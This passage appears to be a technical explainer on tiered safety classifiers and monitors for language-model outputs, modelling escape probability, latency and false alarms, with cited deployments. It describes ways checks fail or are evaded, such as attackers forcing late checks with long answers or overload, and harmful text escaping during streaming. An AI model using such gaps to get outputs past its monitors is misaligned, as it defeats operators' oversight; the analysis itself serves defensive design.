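
For B and D, this escape probability is 1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.24, compared with 0.01 when the same two checks form a stack. It is higher than the 0.20 for B alone because D can cancel B's alarms but can't add any of its own.

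In return, the system is faster and blocks fewer good outputs. If π = 0.001, B flags about 0.58% of outputs, so the mean delay is 50 + 0.0058 × 800 = 55 ms, compared with at least 800 ms for the stack. The false alarm rate is 0.5% × 1% = 0.005%, compared with 1.5%.

Among a million outputs, 1,000 of them bad, escalation lets 240 bad outputs through and blocks 50 good ones. The stack lets 10 bad outputs through and blocks about 14,900 good ones. Escalation avoids about 65 false alarms for each additional escape. Leaving delay aside, the stack is the better choice if an escape does more than about 65 times as much harm as a false alarm.

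The mean delay is 55 ms, but more than 99% of outputs wait 50 ms and the rest wait 850 ms. The 99th percentile is 50 ms if B flags fewer than 1% of outputs and 850 ms if it flags more.

Overlapping misses slightly help an escalation system. If the misses are not independent,

P = m₁ + m₂ − joint miss rate

For B and D, P is therefore between 0.20 and 0.25. It is lowest when B misses everything that D misses, which is the worst case for a stack. P rises with each further check that must object, and reaches the 0.658 mentioned earlier if all four must.

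### A first check that clears, refers or blocks

A first check with a score can do more than flag. It can clear outputs with low scores, block those with high scores and refer the rest to a second check. Let c be the share of bad outputs that it clears and r the share that it refers. Then

P = c + r × m₂

where m₂ is the second check's miss rate on the bad outputs it receives. The false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that the first check blocks, plus the share that it refers times f₂. The mean delay is t₁ plus the share of all outputs referred times t₂.

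The escape probability can't fall below c, because the second check doesn't run on outputs that the first one clears. Even if D caught every bad output it checked, the system with B and D would still let 20% of bad outputs through.

The operator can lower c by lowering the score below which the first check clears an output, but more good outputs then have to wait for the second check. Suppose B's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean 3.42 higher for bad outputs than for good ones. This matches B's miss rate of 0.20 at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The table assumes that D's misses are independent of B's score and that π = 0.001.

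| Good outputs that B doesn't clear | Bad outputs that B clears (c) | Escape probability (P) | Mean delay | False alarm rate (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% | 0.24 | 55 ms | 0.005% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.18 | 59 ms | 0.01% |
| 5% | 3.8% | 0.086 | 91 ms | 0.05% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 0.066 | 131 ms | 0.1% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 0.055 | 211 ms | 0.2% |
| 10%, with B blocking the highest scores | 1.6% | 0.034 | 129 ms | 0.2% |

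In the first five rows, B refers every output it doesn't clear to D. P falls quickly at first and then levels off near 0.05, because D has to confirm every alarm and misses 5% of bad outputs. In the last row, B blocks any output that scores above a threshold that only 0.1% of good outputs exceed, without referring it to D. About 63% of bad outputs score above that threshold, and D can't release them, so P is about half as large as when B refers them.

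The last row is better than D alone on every measure, since D alone has P = 0.05, F = 1% and a delay of 800 ms. But this depends on the checks being independent. If all of D's misses fell among the outputs that B refers, P would be 0.066.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses this three-way rule to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. A probe clears prompts with low scores and blocks those with high scores, and a language model classifies the rest. Referring about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. This error rate gives false alarms more weight than misses, but the paper also reports that the combination had fewer misses than the language model alone when less than 10% of prompts were referred. The techniques did not significantly reduce the success of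 attackers who adapted to the checks.

### Tiered systems in use

Anthropic's systems refer a much larger share of traffic than the 0.58% in the example with B and D. Cunningham and colleagues initially built a system with two classifiers, the first about a third as large as the second. They set the first classifier's threshold so that it flagged "the vast majority" of attacks from internal tests, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second. The phrase "the vast majority" leaves the exact value of c uncertain. If it means 95%, c is 0.05 for those attacks, and if it means 99%, c is 0.01.

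With so few referrals, the first check accounted for most of the compute. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the smaller one uses about 0.33 units on every exchange, and the larger one adds 0.10 on average. The smaller classifier's share is 0.33 / 0.43 = 77%, which matches the figure Cunningham and colleagues report. Replacing the smaller classifier with a probe removed nearly all of that share.

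They tested the version with the probe on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe referred about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, so fewer than one referral in 100 would have ended in a refusal. The second classifier doesn't decide alone in this design. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

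A strong probe score can therefore outweigh a mild pass from the classifier. This lets fewer bad outputs through than requiring both checks to flag an output, but the escape rate still can't fall below the probe's own miss rate.

Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to look for attacks that would draw out detailed answers about weapons. These testers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to a system with one large classifier, five in 569,000 queries to the two-classifier system, and one in about 198,000 queries to the version with the probe. The first two rates are both about 0.009 per thousand queries, which suggests that escalation did little to weaken protection.

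This comparison is weak because it rests on only two and five finds, so the true rates could easily differ by a factor of three in either direction. The two-classifier system also used newer models, and its testers faced different questions and rewards. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it (methods that work on most questions in a domain), but doing so took substantial effort and automated tools.

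OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a safety report from July 2025 on a system that browses the web and uses tools, gives recall for both stages. Recall is the share of target content that a check catches, or 1 − m. A fast classifier decides whether the content concerns biology, with a recall of 96.0%. If it does, a reasoning model decides whether the content could help someone create a biological threat, with a recall of 83.8%. The escalation formula would give

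P = 1 − 0.960 × 0.838 = 0.196

This is only an illustration, because OpenAI measured the two figures on different test sets. The first is recall for all biology in a sample resembling ordinary traffic, and dangerous biology could be easier or harder to recognise. The second comes from deliberately difficult cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The system also scans user messages, tool calls and final answers, so an attack may face several checks. The model refuses many requests too.

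Detecting a topic is easier than detecting harm, which helps keep c low for a topic filter. But the filter also refers all the harmless biology to the second check, and an attacker may be able to disguise the topic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, from March 2026, describes the same arrangement for cybersecurity, with a topic classifier first and a reasoning model second.

Companies outside the AI laboratories use escalation too. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes how the delivery company DoorDash replaced a moderation system that relied entirely on language models. Fast internal models now filter the obvious cases among millions of daily messages, and a language model scores the less clear ones on several scales. Pereira credits the design with fewer safety incidents. An incident count doesn't give a miss rate, though, because it also depends on how many bad messages people send.

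### A case where the first check sets the floor

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a three-stage system loses at each stage. The system screens prompts for jailbreak attempts, but the calculations would be the same for outputs. The first stage uses pattern rules. The second is LightGBM, a classifier made of many decision trees that runs on an ordinary processor, and the third is Mamba-130M, a small language model that runs on a GPU. A stage blocks a prompt that scores above 0.65, clears one that scores below 0.35 and refers the rest to the next stage.

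On prompts from familiar sources, the rules settled 17.8%, LightGBM 80.4% and Mamba only 1.9%. The researchers also tested the system on 3,196 attacks from sources that were not in LightGBM's training data. The rules caught one attack, LightGBM raised the total to 889 and Mamba raised it to 1,286. The other 1,910 (60%) escaped, although Mamba run on its own caught 97.5% of the attacks. Only about 670 prompts reached Mamba, so LightGBM must have cleared most of the attacks that escaped. It often gave unfamiliar attacks very low scores, and the system does not send prompts with very low scores to Mamba.

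Majhi and colleagues widened the band of scores that the system refers, from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65. This raised the share of unfamiliar attacks caught from roughly 31% to 40% and added 3.5 ms to the mean latency. The change made almost no difference to accuracy on familiar prompts, so an operator who tuned the band on those prompts would have seen no reason to widen it.

This system also saves less than it appears to. Each prompt incurs the cost of every stage it reaches, so the mean cost, like the mean time in series, weights each stage by the share of prompts that reach it. Majhi and colleagues price each stage by renting a machine for the time that one prompt takes:

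dollars per million prompts = hourly price × milliseconds per prompt / 3.6

(The paper prints 3,600 as the divisor, which would give the cost per thousand.) LightGBM costs $2.77 per million prompts and Mamba costs $6.80. In the test with unfamiliar attacks, almost every prompt reached LightGBM and 20.3% went on to Mamba, so the three stages should cost about 2.77 + 0.203 × 6.80 = $4.15 per million prompts. The paper's figure of $3.58 results from counting only the cost of the stage that settled each prompt. If the three stages cost $4.15, running Mamba on every prompt costs 1.6 times as much, rather than the reported 1.9 times.

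The three stages saved no time compared with running Mamba alone. Mamba took 24 ms on average and LightGBM took 49 ms, while the full system averaged 33 ms on familiar prompts and 43 ms in the other test. A first check that is cheap to run isn't necessarily fast, so an operator who wants to cut delay has to compare running times rather than prices.

The second check's log contains only referred outputs, so the first check's misses don't appear in it. An operator can look for them by running the second check on a random sample of cleared outputs after their release, which adds no delay. But when bad outputs are rare, this finds few of them. With a million outputs a day and π = 0.001, B clears about 200 bad outputs. A 1% sample of all cleared outputs contains about 9,900 outputs, two of them bad. D would raise about 100 alarms on the sample, and a reviewer would have to find the two real ones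 among them. Running known bad outputs through the first check gives a more precise estimate of c, provided they resemble those in real traffic.

### When a check runs out of time

An operator who can't wait for the slowest calls may set a time limit. The system then needs a rule for checks that haven't answered when the limit expires. If a late check counts as a pass, and lateness is unrelated to whether the check would have caught the output, its miss rate becomes

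m + (1 − m) × q

where q is the probability that it is late. With m = 0.1 and q = 1%, the miss rate rises from 0.1 to 0.109.

The effect on several checks depends on whether they are late together. For three such checks, P rises from 0.001 to 0.0013 if each is late independently. If a single overload delays all three, every bad output escapes during the overload, and P rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.011. Adding more checks on the same overloaded machines can't bring P below 0.01, just as adding checks that share a blind spot can't remove it.

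If a late check counts as an alarm instead, lateness causes more false alarms on good outputs rather than letting more bad outputs through. The table compares the rules for three checks with m = 0.1, f = 0.5% and q = 1%.

| Rule for late checks | P, late independently | P, all late together | F, late independently | F, all late together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check is ever late | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
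| Late counts as a pass | 0.0013 | 0.011 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Late counts as an alarm | 0.00097 | 0.00099 | 4.4% | 2.5% |

If late checks count as passes, an overload that delays all the checks at once lets through many more bad outputs than independent delays would. If late checks raise alarms instead, the shared overload is better than independent delays, because the false alarms fall on the same outputs and fewer outputs are wrongly flagged.

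If late checks count as passes, a shorter time limit lets more bad outputs through. Suppose the four checks in the example run in parallel and their running times are exponentially distributed, with the example's times as the means. With a limit of one second, D is late 29% of the time, which raises its miss rate from 0.05 to 0.32, and P rises from 0.0005 to 0.0033. With a limit of 3.7 seconds, D is late only 1% of the time and P is 0.0006.

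The operator could set different rules for different checks, counting a late result from D as a pass but a late result from A, B or C as an alarm. With the one-second limit, A, B and C are late so rarely that this adds only about 0.13 percentage points to the false alarm rate. If an overload delayed all four checks 1% of the time, the system would block outputs during the overload instead of releasing them unchecked. P would stay at about 0.003, compared with 0.013 if every late result counted as a pass.

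These calculations assume that checks are no more likely to be late on bad outputs than on good ones. An attacker can try to make them late on bad outputs, for example by asking for an answer too long for a check to read in time, or by sending enough traffic to overload the checks. If a late check counts as a pass, the operator should measure q on bad outputs, including long ones and those sent under heavy load.

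When a call fails, as when it is late, the system must either pass the output without a verdict or block it. Traefik's component for parallel guards returns an error when a guard fails, which in effect treats the failure as an alarm. OpenAI lists a "system reliability" above 99.9% for each stage of its biology safeguard. If that is the share of calls that return a verdict, passing outputs when calls fail would add at most about 0.002 to P, which is small compared with the share of bad outputs that the checks miss.

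### Checking during generation

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so a user who has to wait for the whole answer and then for the checks may wait many seconds. Many systems instead check the answer in chunks and show each chunk once it has passed. If the model writes v tokens a second, a chunk has k tokens and the check takes t seconds, the user sees the first chunk after

k / v + t

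Suppose the answer has 500 tokens, the model writes 50 tokens a second, and each call to the check takes 50 ms and has a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The last column gives the number of tokens the check reads if every call restarts from the beginning of the answer.

| Chunk size | Calls | Wait for the first text | False alarm rate, if calls err independently | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 1 | 10.05 s | 0.5% | 500 |
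| 100 tokens | 5 | 2.05 s | 2.5% | 1,500 |
| 50 tokens | 10 | 1.05 s | 4.9% | 2,750 |
| 10 tokens | 50 | 0.25 s | 22.2% | 12,750 |

Rereading earlier text gives the check context it may need to recognise harm. A check that reads only the newest chunk reads 500 tokens in total, but it can miss a harmful instruction split between two chunks. Storing the results for earlier text, where the check allows it, avoids most of the extra work of rereading.

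The actual false alarm rate should be lower than the table suggests, because successive calls cover much of the same text and tend to give the same result. But it still grows with the number of calls. Anthropic's probe produces a score at every token, so a long harmless answer gives it hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens, using a 16-token window in training and a running average in deployment. One unusual token is then not enough to block an answer, but the probe also needs several suspicious tokens before it reacts to a harmful one.

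Small chunks help only if the check can keep up with the model. D takes 800 ms per chunk, while the model finishes a 10-token chunk every 200 ms. If one machine runs D, the chunks queue and the last one appears after about 40 seconds, four times as long as the model takes to write the answer. For one machine to keep up, chunks have to be at least v × t = 40 tokens long, which makes the first wait 1.6 seconds. With four machines taking turns, 10-token chunks would work and the first wait would be one second.

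Holding back each chunk until it has been checked still lets more bad output through than holding back the whole answer. The check has less text to judge from, and a chunk that has been released can't be withdrawn if a later one is flagged. Suppose a harmful passage fills three chunks and the check has an independent 10% chance of missing each one. The first chunk then gets through 10% of the time, even though the whole passage gets through only 0.1% of the time.

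Whether harmful text that comes before a flag counts as an escape depends on the policy, and that choice can change a published miss rate. In their tests on recorded jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues counted a flag at any point while the model was writing as a successful defence. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed, since some of the harmful text may come before the flag.

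### Text shown before its verdict

Some systems show each token as the model writes it, and stop the answer or remove it if a check later flags it. This adds no latency, but anything shown before the flag has already escaped, because a person may have read or copied it, or a program may have acted on it.

While the check takes t seconds to notice something bad, the model shows about v × t more tokens. At v = 50 tokens a second, that is two or three tokens for B and 40 for D. A bad output shorter than this escapes in full, whatever the check's miss rate. A password or a destructive command can easily fit into 40 tokens, so D's escape probability for such outputs is 1 instead of 0.05.

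Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a guide for its Azure OpenAI service, describes both designs. By default, the service filters text before it appears, which Microsoft recommends for applications that can't remove text afterwards, such as customer chatbots in regulated industries. For applications where low latency is critical, an asynchronous filter lets text appear as the model writes it. In *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a user whose answers were stalling reported much faster responses after switching to asynchronous filtering.

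OpenAI says that for GPT-5.4 Thinking it asynchronously blocks individual messages with high-risk cyber content when the customer has arranged for OpenAI not to retain their data and the user hasn't joined a programme for trusted security work. Where it does retain data, it monitors use and acts against malicious users afterwards. These measures can deter people and limit repeated misuse, but they don't lower the escape probability of the first bad output.

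OpenAI acknowledges that users of ChatGPT agent might briefly see forbidden biological information in a summary of the model's reasoning or in its record of actions, even though the system then blocks the final answer. OpenAI considers this information unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm. In calculating P, an output includes everything the recipient can see.

### Generating a hidden answer while input checks run

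Starting the model before a verdict arrives is safe if nobody sees the answer. NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation* describes this for input checks, which read the user's request. Normally the model waits until they have passed the request. With speculative generation, the model and the input checks start together, and the system keeps the answer hidden. If the checks reject the request first, the system cancels the model's work. If the model finishes first, the system waits for the verdict and discards the answer if the request fails. Output checks then examine any answer that remains, so the total time is

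max(input check time, generation time) + output check time

Suppose an input check takes 800 ms, the model needs 10 seconds and an output check takes 50 ms. Running the input check in parallel with the model cuts the user's wait from 10.85 seconds to 10.05. If the answer is so short that the model needs only 200 ms, the saving is 200 ms.

Running the input check alongside generation wastes computation on requests that the system then rejects. In NVIDIA's example, 2% of requests are unsafe, and the system discards the tokens it generated for them. If the system stops generating as soon as an 800 ms input check rejects a request, the model has written about 40 of 500 tokens, so the extra work is about 2% × 40 / 500 = 0.16% of normal generation. False alarms from the input check add slightly to this.

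Running the input checks this way doesn't change the escape probability, because the system still waits for the same verdicts before releasing an answer. Input and output checks both miss some unsafe content, so this doesn't support NVIDIA's claim that users will see no unsafe responses. The feature is experimental and works only when the system delivers the answer all at once. If an application asks for streaming, the software runs the input checks first instead.

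The same idea could work with held-back chunks. In the example with 50-token chunks, the first chunk is ready to show after 1.05 seconds, so an input check that takes 800 ms would add no delay. An AI agent can send an email or delete a file while its answer is still hidden, so the system would also have to hold back those actions until the input checks have passed.
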